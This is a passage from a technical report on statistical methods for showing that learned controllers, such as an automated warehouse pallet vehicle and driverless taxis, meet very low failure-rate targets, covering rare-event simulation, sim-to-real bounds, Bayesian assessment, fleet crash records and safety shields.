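The relative error is again about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

This was easy because the example specified which situation was dangerous. In general, the best $q$ would produce only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities, but finding it requires already knowing the failures.

Long episodes make the choice harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at its steps. If each of the 100 steps in an episode has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight of the whole run can range from 0.00003 to almost 14,000, so a few runs may determine the entire estimate.

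### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Subset simulation, a widely used version, defines nested events $F_1\supset F_2\supset\dots\supset F_L$, the last of which is the failure, and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

$$p=P(F_1)\prod_{l=2}^{L}P(F_l\mid F_{l-1}).$$

For the vehicle, the events could be ever smaller gaps between the vehicle and a person. The engineers run 20,000 episodes and keep the 10% with the smallest gaps. They make slightly altered copies of these, perhaps with a pedestrian stepping out a little sooner, and discard any copy whose gap is wider than the current threshold. Then they keep the 10% of the new set with the smallest gaps and repeat. Ten steps with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of $0.1^{10}=10^{-10}$.

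Wang and colleagues estimate that the total number of runs is roughly the number per level times $|\log_{10}p|$. At the vehicle's limit, that is about 190,000 runs instead of $3.6\times10^{11}$.

The altered copies resemble the runs they came from, so they carry less information than independent runs. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adds that too few samples at a level can make the estimate substantially inaccurate. Small errors in the same direction also accumulate. If every step is estimated at 0.08 instead of 0.1, the final estimate is about nine times too low.

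Splitting also needs a score that measures how close a run came to failure. Wang and colleagues try to learn this score from examples that people have labelled as failures or normal cases. On images of handwritten digits, their estimates had 400 to 500 times less error than those from ordinary subset simulation, as judged by extensive plain simulation. They applied the method to image classifiers and language models rather than controllers. The learned score may also miss kinds of failure absent from the labelled examples.

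### Missing a failure mode

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever failure is possible. This condition isn't enough in practice, because a dangerous situation that is possible in the simulator may still never turn up.

Suppose low sun through the loading door also dazzles the vehicle's camera in one encounter in 100,000, and a tenth of these encounters end in an incursion. The true failure probability is then $1.1\times10^{-6}$, eleven times the earlier estimate. The 200,000 simulated encounters include only about 100,000 without a kneeling person, so the designer can expect one encounter with glare and 0.1 failures from glare. In about 90% of such studies, the designer would see no failure from glare and would report $10^{-7}$ with an apparent error of 10%.

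Subset simulation could miss the kneeling people too. A vehicle that detects them gives them plenty of room, while one that doesn't detect them drives into them, so there are few near misses. The first 20,000 encounters would include about two with kneeling people, and the first level would probably discard both as too safe. The later levels would explore near misses with walking people and might give a failure probability of $10^{-10}$, although kneeling people alone contribute $10^{-7}$.

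*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports this kind of error in an experiment on four simulated systems, most with conventional controllers. The systems' failure probabilities were between $2\times10^{-5}$ and $7\times10^{-5}$. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs, and $10^7$ plain runs provided the reference values.

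One system was a pendulum that could fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method, an established way of adapting $q$, sampled only one of these failures. Its estimates averaged 54% below the reference but varied by only about five percentage points between trials, so repeating the method would not have revealed the error.

Delecki and colleagues' own method uses a neural network to choose disturbances according to the current state, and trains it to imitate the whole distribution of failures. The method sampled both kinds of fall, and its estimates averaged 4% below the reference. The reference is based on about 196 failures, so it has an error of around 7%.

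A partial remedy for splitting is to search in many directions at once. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) divides the possible inputs by direction and estimates the most that each unfinished direction could still add to the failure probability. The algorithm stops only when their combined contribution would be small. For importance sampling, engineers can draw a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of runs from the targeted distribution and the rest from the natural one, so that no weight exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$.

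Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit on the weights to derive an upper bound on the failure probability:

$$p\le\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

$\bar Z$ and $\hat V$ are the mean and variance of the weighted failures, and the bound holds with confidence $1-\beta$. On a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for ordinary sampling. The reference value, from $10^8$ runs, was 0.0137. The targeted region missed some of the failures, but the natural samples still covered them.

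This safeguard requires many runs when failures are very rare, because the last term remains even if no run fails. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 95% confidence, that term falls to $2.8\times10^{-10}$ only after about $6\times10^{10}$ runs, more than the zero-failure bound requires in plain simulation. Importance sampling therefore saves the most runs when engineers trust that they have found all the important failures, and far fewer when they want a guarantee that doesn't depend on having found them.

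### How low current studies reach

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic around an automated vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments. Most moments in traffic cannot lead to a crash, so they removed these from the training data, which eliminated 99.8% of the steps in the basic highway setting. Only the most critical vehicle could depart from natural behaviour at any moment, which kept the importance-sampling weights manageable.

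They tested a simulated automated vehicle over 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway:

| | Plain simulation | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes collected | $2.34\times10^8$ | $3.15\times10^6$ |
| Crashes per episode, before weighting | $1.58\times10^{-7}$ | $3.21\times10^{-3}$ |
| Episodes needed for a 30% margin of error at 90% confidence | $1.9\times10^8$ | $9.1\times10^4$ on average |

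After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, too few to detect an error of a few per cent. They were enough to detect a larger error in another training scheme, in which the traffic learned from episodes generated by its own changing policy. That scheme underestimated the crash rate, and its output alone might not have shown the problem. At $10^{-10}$, checking against plain simulation is rarely practical.

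*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used related methods to test the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in a simulated town. It estimated $3.01\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. A 2025 version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports about 3,500 test episodes in around 936 hours on several cloud servers, or roughly 16 minutes per episode. At that pace, $3.6\times10^{11}$ episodes would take 11 million years.

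*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies importance sampling to a learned policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot. The policy's baseline failure rate is about $3.6\times10^{-4}$ per run. Plain simulation can check a rate this high, since 280,000 runs would produce about 100 failures. Fifty trials on the physical robot would most likely produce none. The rate is about 1.3 million times the rate allowed per episode for the pallet vehicle. The study therefore supports using importance sampling on learned policies, but not its accuracy at the strictest targets.

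### What the simulator leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the simulated failure rate may be far from the real one. Let $u$ be the probability that a real episode contains a situation the simulator omits, and let $r$ be the probability that the vehicle fails in such an episode. Then

$$p_{\text{real}}=(1-u)\,p_{\text{sim}}+u\,r.$$

If $p_{\text{sim}}=10^{-10}$ and $u=10^{-6}$, the real probability could be from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-6}$. To stay within $2.8\times10^{-10}$, the vehicle would have to survive all but about one in 5,600 of the situations that nobody simulated. The simulation provides no evidence about whether it would.

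Engineers can estimate $u$ by recording real episodes and checking whether the simulator could have produced them. If it could have produced every one of three million ten-second episodes, the $3/n$ bound would show that $u$ is below $10^{-6}$. That is about 8,300 hours of driving, which ten vehicles could complete in five weeks. Reducing the bound to $10^{-10}$ would take 10,000 times as much driving. People must also notice what the simulator lacks, which is hard if the vehicle's sensors missed it.

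Feng and colleagues used an environment with considerable gaps of this kind. They cite a model that describes driving scenarios in six layers, but their tests mainly varied two, road geometry and moving objects. They left other layers, including weather, for later work.

Errors in how a simulator models the situations it does include also matter more for rare failures. Suppose the vehicle aims to stop 50 centimetres from a person, as in the earlier braking example. Its average stopping position is the same in the simulator and on the real floor, but the standard deviation is 8 centimetres in the simulator and 9 on the floor. The probability of reaching the person is then $2.1\times10^{-10}$ per stop in the simulator and $1.4\times10^{-8}$ on the floor, almost 70 times higher.

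Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against crash records from Michigan. Simulated human drivers had $2.93\times10^{-6}$ crashes per mile, compared with $3.00\times10^{-6}$ in the records. The rates agree partly because the researchers calibrated the simulator's human error rates to crash data, as they explain in Part I of the study (2026). The proportions of crash types and locations were also similar, which provides additional support. The comparison tests how well the simulator represents human drivers, but it cannot show whether the simulator reproduces the errors of an automated vehicle's cameras.

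Simulation is more useful for rejecting a controller than for approving one. An error in the traffic model probably can't explain a crash rate 1,000 times that of human drivers. The tests also revealed a fault at roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed. A very low estimated crash rate is less informative because it could result from an omission in the simulator.

### Bounding the gap with real trials

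Several recent methods combine many simulated runs with a few real ones, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the simulator. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) reviews some of them. One method assumes a maximum gap between simulation and reality, so its bound is wrong if the real gap is larger. Another, SureSim, runs matched pairs of simulated and real trials and estimates the difference. This works well for common outcomes, but when incursions are rare, nearly every pair would be safe in both settings. After $n$ such pairs, the probability of an incursion that the simulation misses could still be as high as $3/n$.

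Chen and Weng's own method requires no assumption about the simulators' accuracy. For each candidate failure probability $\mu$, an imaginary gambler bets against it before every real trial, using a collection of simulators to choose the stake $\lambda_t$. If the outcome is $y_t$, equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the gambler's wealth becomes

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\big[1+\lambda_t(y_t-\mu)\big].$$

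If $\mu$ is correct, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the probability of ever multiplying the initial wealth by 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore reject any $\mu$ for which the wealth reaches that level. Bad simulators lead to poor bets and leave a wider range of values unrejected, but they don't invalidate the result. The tester can look at the data after every trial without losing the guarantee, unlike in an ordinary fixed-size test.

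In experiments, the method gave intervals about 52% narrower than existing methods on average, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. That could save a robotics team a lot of testing, but it doesn't help much with failures that never appear. Because $\lambda_t$ must stay above $-1/(1-\mu)$, each clean trial can multiply the wealth by at most $1/(1-\mu)$. After $n$ clean trials, the tester can reject $\mu$ only if $(1-\mu)^n\le0.05$, which is exactly the zero-failure bound. After 30 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore still at least 9.5%, however good the simulators are.

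*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) applies a similar principle to deciding whether to release a policy. The algorithm collects real runs in batches and promotes a candidate policy only once an upper bound on its real expected cost falls within the limit. It stops if the data budget runs out first. For each candidate, the probability of a false promotion is at most a level set for that test. At the vehicle's limit, this would again take an enormous number of real runs.

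Another approach bounds the simulator's error at each step. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the distance between a model's predicted next state and the average next state of the noisy system it represents. The bound covers all states and actions and holds with a stated confidence, so a controller can allow for the largest possible error. But a bound on the error in the average doesn't determine how often the system departs far from that average, and the 8 and 9 centimetre cases in the braking example differed only in this.

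Many methods assume there is no gap between training and deployment. Prashant and Easwaran, for example, assume that the trajectories sampled in training represent those in deployment, and they describe this assumption as trivial.

### What approval bodies ask of a simulator

The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) allow manufacturers to use simulated tests if they show that the simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing their results with those of physical tests. For the pallet vehicle, such a comparison could validate the simulated braking distances and sensor ranges, which engineers can measure in every physical trial. It couldn't directly validate a simulated incursion rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, because the physical tests would almost certainly contain no incursions to compare.

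*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) recommends importance sampling for estimating rare failures, along with stress tests in which a learning algorithm searches for the most likely failure. Either method may miss some scenarios, so neither guarantees how the system will perform.

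## Evidence from operation in the real world

A vehicle in ordinary service operates around real floors, lighting and people, so nobody has to show that a simulator resembles them. Large fleets also accumulate hours much faster than a test team can. But a large fleet still needs years to demonstrate a limit of $10^{-7}$ incursions per hour, unless the manufacturer can add other evidence or count hours driven by earlier versions of the controller. Driverless cars have the best-documented records for judging how much either option helps.

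### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. With no deaths during the test, the zero-failure formula gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx2.75\times10^{8}.$$

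The cars would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the best case. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to support a claim about injuries.

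At 25 miles per hour, the fatality rate for American drivers is about $2.7\times10^{-7}$ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. The pallet vehicle may therefore enter an occupied area at a lower hourly rate than this.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation leaves out anything an assessor knew about the cars before the test. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that strong confidence after a test requires strong confidence before it. They and several colleagues have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to include that earlier confidence without exaggerating it.

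Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution. When failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, including parts that the assessor chose only for mathematical convenience.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate $X$ is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a lowest conceivable rate $p_l$. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim $X\le p$ after $k$ failures in $n$ miles. That prior always has just two possible rates, $x_1\le\epsilon$ and $x_3$ at or just above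 $p$, and the resulting confidence is

$$\frac{\theta\,L(x_1)}{\theta\,L(x_1)+(1-\theta)\,L(x_3)},\qquad L(x)=x^k(1-x)^{n-k}.$$

In the published example, the developers aim for a fatality rate a hundredth of the human rate, so $\epsilon=1.09\times10^{-10}$ per mile. The assessor is 90% confident that they have met this target, and wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

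If nobody dies, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies them by about $e^{p-\epsilon}$, so

$$n=\frac{\ln(19/9)}{p-\epsilon}\approx6.9\times10^{7}.$$

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the cars' safety needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, to reach 95%. But the assessor had most of that confidence before the cars drove a mile, and cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete the distance without a death 47% of the time. By the same formula, an assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, and one who starts with 50% needs about as many as RAND calculated.

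The method is much less generous once people die. Zhao and colleagues also consider a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, after 43 deaths:

| Method | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical test | 5.0 billion |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior (a standard default) | 6.3 billion |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 6.4 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 78.9 billion |

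Zhao and colleagues put the difference at 10 to 20 times. It arises because the worst prior changes. The assessor said only that the rate was probably at or below the goal, so the worst prior can now put the 90% at the lowest conceivable rate, $p_l$, which the example sets at $10^{-15}$ per mile. Cars that good would almost never kill anyone, so each death is strong evidence against that rate. The requirement therefore depends on $p_l$, which hardly anyone would think to argue about beforehand.

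For the pallet vehicle, suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the incursion rate is at most $10^{-9}$ per hour, a hundredth of the limit. About 7.5 million hours without an incursion would be enough, instead of 30 million. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running round the clock would take ten months to log them. If one incursion occurred and the lowest conceivable rate were $10^{-12}$ per hour, the requirement would rise to about 120 million hours, or 14 years for the same fleet.

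No operating record, however long, can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below the goal the rate might be.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

The ten-month figure requires someone to justify 90% confidence in a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour before the fleet starts work. The first version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), called finding strong enough priors an unsolved problem. It and the later paper suggest simulation, verification and experience with similar systems as possible sources.

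As discussed earlier, simulation leaves out some situations, and nobody has an accepted way to turn careful development into a probability.

In principle, experience with similar systems can produce a probability. An assessor could count how many of the earlier controllers that passed the same checks later met the goal. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of such controllers meet the goal, the assessor would need 29 earlier controllers that all met it. Showing that even one controller has no more than $10^{-9}$ incursions per hour takes three billion hours of operation without an incursion.

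Trends in test records are attractive as evidence because the records contain more events. Safety drivers in test cars take over when something seems wrong, and these takeovers usually become rarer as developers improve the software. The 2019 paper fitted growth models to 528 takeovers in 51 months of Waymo's records and estimated a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover.

Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and they may pay less attention as the software improves. A falling trend also doesn't mean that every update helps, and it includes no data on the latest update, which the next prediction is about.

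Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about systems with learned components, combining evidence from trials, development and monitoring. For each claim, assessors list reasons why it might be false and try to answer them. Critics can then see the basis for a prior. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from such arguments as "very much a research topic", and expect many assessments to remain qualitative.

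In Zhao and colleagues' example, the 90% confidence comes mainly from simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. These subsystems are the most believable source of the figure, but the figure applies to the vehicle as a whole. A manufacturer who removed them and kept the network would have to establish confidence again from the start.

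### When a long clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations treat each mile or demand as an independent test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor isn't quite sure the tests are independent. The model has two unknowns: the probability $x$ that a test fails, and the probability $\lambda$ that a test fails if the previous one did. Tests are independent if $\lambda=x$. If $\lambda=1$, the system either fails every test or passes every test.

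In their first example, an assessor is 75% confident that a protection system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000, the upper edge of the SIL 4 band. The table applies their worst-case method to a record without failures, assuming for illustration a 1% doubt that failures cluster together:

| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
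|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.99% | 79% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.99% | 34% |

This counterintuitive fall occurs because a system that exactly meets its goal would fail five times on average in 500,000 tests, and the record shows too few failures to fit that well. An all-or-nothing system fits the record better. In practice, this could mean that the tests were all easy or that whoever judged the results could not recognise a failure.

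In another of their examples, 100,000 tests without failure support a failure probability of at most $4.7\times10^{-5}$ at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. Even a 0.35% doubt about independence raises that bound to 0.1, more than two thousand times higher.

A real possibility that the system has no faults prevents the collapse, because a fault-free system would produce a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao apply this argument to simple nuclear protection software but not to automated driving. A few failures also prevent the collapse, because they show that the tests can detect failures and that the system isn't all-or-nothing. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after far more testing.

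The pallet vehicle's manufacturer can't rely on perfection either. It could reduce the doubt directly by spreading the operating hours over many warehouses and seasons, and by staging incursions with dummies to check that the logging system records them.

### Proven-in-use claims

Functional safety standards already allow some arguments from experience. Under a "proven in use" claim, a manufacturer uses the operating history of existing software as evidence for a new application. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a guide to the statistics, because they found the relevant annex of IEC 61508 sparse and sometimes misleading.

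They describe a typical client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs showing about $10^8$ hours of operation without failure. That is over three times what the zero-failure formula requires. The client's claim that the operating system is reliable enough generally fails anyway, because the formula applies only under conditions that the client hasn't shown to hold.

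The software must be the same, and it must always respond to the same input in the same way. Most programs, including a controller that tracks pedestrians, keep some memory of earlier inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood allow this if the program regularly returns to a known starting state, because everything it receives between two resets can then count as one long input. For the pallet vehicle, that input could be a whole delivery if the controller clears its memory at the dock. The manufacturer would then need about $3\times10^8$ clean deliveries, which amount to the same $3\times10^7$ hours.

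The software must also be used in the same way, and they insist that the distribution of inputs be identical, not merely similar. For example, some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its critical function. If a rare combination of inputs switches this mode on, and that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail despite its perfect record. The earlier formula for operational profiles relaxes this requirement, but only for situations that occurred in the old application.

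Hidden dependencies cause similar trouble. In one assessment, the developers assured the assessors that the software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A learned controller could have dependencies that its developers never chose, such as relying on the colour of one customer's safety vests to recognise people.

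Finally, someone must have recorded every failure, including any that another failure masked. This may be the hardest condition to meet for the pallet vehicle, because an incursion might go unreported if the person steps aside unharmed.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo, which operates taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and publishes the reductions. The table gives the number of Waymo crashes that these reductions imply. The 95% intervals were calculated from these counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

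| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and increases the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It does not correct the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

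These details cannot easily explain such a large improvement. An earlier, peer-reviewed analysis of about 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large difference. Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. With 64 crashes, the interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63.

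IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies' mileage was not available. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the IIHS report also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### From miles to hours

At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, 100 million miles take about 3.3 million hours. If no event of a given kind occurred in that time, the record would support a rate of at most

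$$\frac{3}{3.3\times10^{6}}\approx9\times10^{-7}\ \text{per hour},$$

just inside the SIL 2 band. The pallet vehicle's limit would require 900 million miles without an event, and the upper edge of SIL 4 would require nine billion.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles correspond to about nine million hours of driving. Its three crashes with serious injury or death give an estimated rate of $3.3\times10^{-7}$ per hour, with an upper limit of $9.7\times10^{-7}$. Crashes causing any injury occurred at a rate of about $2\times10^{-5}$ per hour, which is above the SIL 1 band. Human drivers' rates were several times higher on both measures, so a fleet can be much safer than the drivers it replaces and still have a crash rate above the strictest integrity targets.

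The fleet has nearly reached RAND's 275 million miles, but not under RAND's conditions, because the published outcome combines deaths with serious injuries and the fleet used many versions of the software over those miles.

Waymo's safety evidence is weaker in cities where it has driven fewer miles. It reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or the Atlanta area, a 100% reduction from the human rate in each. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles are enough to support an upper limit of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, Waymo drove only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and would have about a 15% chance of having none.

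### Updates, new areas and remote help

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) comments on the RAND calculation and points out that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. The growth in Waymo's mileage gives an idea of how much new experience one version can collect. An earlier edition of Waymo's data ended at 220.6 million miles in March 2026, so the fleet drove about 51 million miles in the following three months. The implied number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three, although Waymo leaves a crash out of this count if it can't obtain the police report in time.

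A version that lasted one month would drive about 17 million miles. If it had no serious-injury crashes, that mileage would support a claim of at most 0.18 such crashes per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. To repeat RAND's fatality test, the fleet would have to keep the same version for 16 months at the same monthly mileage.

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry some evidence over. The assessor states a probability $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again finds the worst compatible prior. Suppose the old version has just completed its 69 million miles:

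| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version started with 90% confidence in an excellent rate, while the new one has only a weaker claim based on comparison. A very long clean record for the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. Such a record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, and the new version may be worse than that and also fail its own target.

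When the figures are scaled to the pallet vehicle, even with 99% confidence it would need about two million hours of driving after each release. A fleet of 1,000 would take nearly three months to drive that long, so a manufacturer that retrains monthly would never finish before the next retraining. The 99% confidence would also be hard to justify, because retraining can greatly change a policy's behaviour.

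The same calculation applies when a fleet moves to a new city. Crash rates vary widely between cities. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. In the IIHS study, as ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure probably reflects a small number of miles, but an average over four cities can't predict the result in a fifth. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison doesn't apply to them either.

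If remote staff can advise a vehicle that stops and asks for help, its operating record is evidence about the vehicle and the staff together. Suppose the pallet vehicle asks for help once in 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of these situations would end in an incursion without the staff. These situations alone would then cause $10^{-5}$ incursions per hour in a vehicle without remote assistance, a hundred times the limit. The record therefore can't be used by a customer who buys the vehicle without the remote service, or by the original operator if it later assigns each employee ten times as many vehicles.

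### Why a crash rate is not a hazard rate

A crash rate covers the whole vehicle and includes crashes the vehicle did not cause. Of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's data, 88 were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle. If another driver runs into a stationary taxi, the taxi's steering function has not failed, so counting that crash against the function would overstate its failure rate.

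Crash counts can also understate the rate of dangerous failures, which is the more dangerous error. A steering function can fail without causing a crash because the brakes stop the vehicle, the road is empty or a pedestrian jumps clear. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, or about $8\times10^{-7}$ per hour. Such injuries are the outcome most like the one the warehouse wants to prevent, but their rate doesn't show how often a taxi came dangerously close to someone. If one incursion in 100 injured a person, a pallet vehicle with $10^{-7}$ injuries per hour would have $10^{-5}$ incursions per hour, 100 times its target.

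The ratio also depends on the surroundings. Trained warehouse staff may step aside more reliably than visitors, so the same controller could have a good injury record at one site and a bad one at another. Koopman adds that a low average can hide places or groups where the risk is concentrated, like the dock beside the canteen.

To support a hazard rate for the learned steering controller, the manufacturer would have to log every entry into an occupied area, harmful or not, using sensors that don't share the vehicle's blind spots. It would also have to log every time another safeguard intervened, because a clean record may be due to the brakes rather than the controller.

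## Proofs, shields and independent protective functions

Demonstrating a rate of $10^{-7}$ incursions per hour through testing, simulation or operating records is slow, because all three rely on counting events that almost never happen. Engineers can reduce the counting by proving that certain actions cannot lead to an incursion and restricting the controller to those actions, or by relying on a separate, conventional scanner and brake to protect people instead of the learned controller.

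### Building a shield

A shield is a component that checks each action of a learned controller against a model and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) construct a shield by solving a game. The controller chooses actions, the environment responds in any way the model permits, and the controller loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can keep the system out of unsafe states forever. The shield allows only actions certain to lead to another such state.

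Suppose the pallet vehicle drives towards an area where people are working, along an aisle divided into cells. Its state consists of the gap (the number of free cells ahead) and its speed in cells per step. At each step the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, up to a maximum of three, and the vehicle then moves that many cells. If it moves further than the gap, it causes an incursion.

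The algorithm starts with all the states outside the occupied area. In the first round it removes those in which even braking causes an incursion at the next step. In later rounds it removes states in which every action leads to an incursion or to a state already removed. Here it finishes after two rounds:

| Speed | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
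| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Removed in round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Safe |

A vehicle at speed 3 with a gap of 2 hasn't touched the occupied area, but even if it brakes, it will be at speed 2 with a gap of 0 and will enter the area on the next step. The shield has to act before the vehicle reaches that state. At speed 2 with a gap of 5, it forbids accelerating, because that would bring the vehicle to speed 3 with a gap of 2, but it lets the controller brake or hold speed.

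In this example, each command has only one possible outcome unless the floor is slippery. On a slippery floor, any move may carry the vehicle one cell further than commanded, so the algorithm has to allow for the worst case at every move. The smallest safe gap then rises from 1 cell to 2 at speed 2, and from 3 cells to 5 at speed 3.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second can flow in, and the inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Their game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could gain six litres before the valve can close again.

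Within the model, a shielded vehicle meets the almost-sure constraint even if its network steers at random. Nobody has to verify the network, which makes shields attractive for learned controllers. A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct its choice afterwards. Correcting the choice afterwards also works with a frozen policy that was trained without a shield.

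A shield used in training has to stay in place afterward. If the learner gets the ordinary reward when the shield corrects a dangerous action, training does not discourage it from choosing that action again. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested shielding on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training, but in most experiments their final policies behaved less safely without the shield than policies that had never had one, even when the learner had been penalized for blocked actions.

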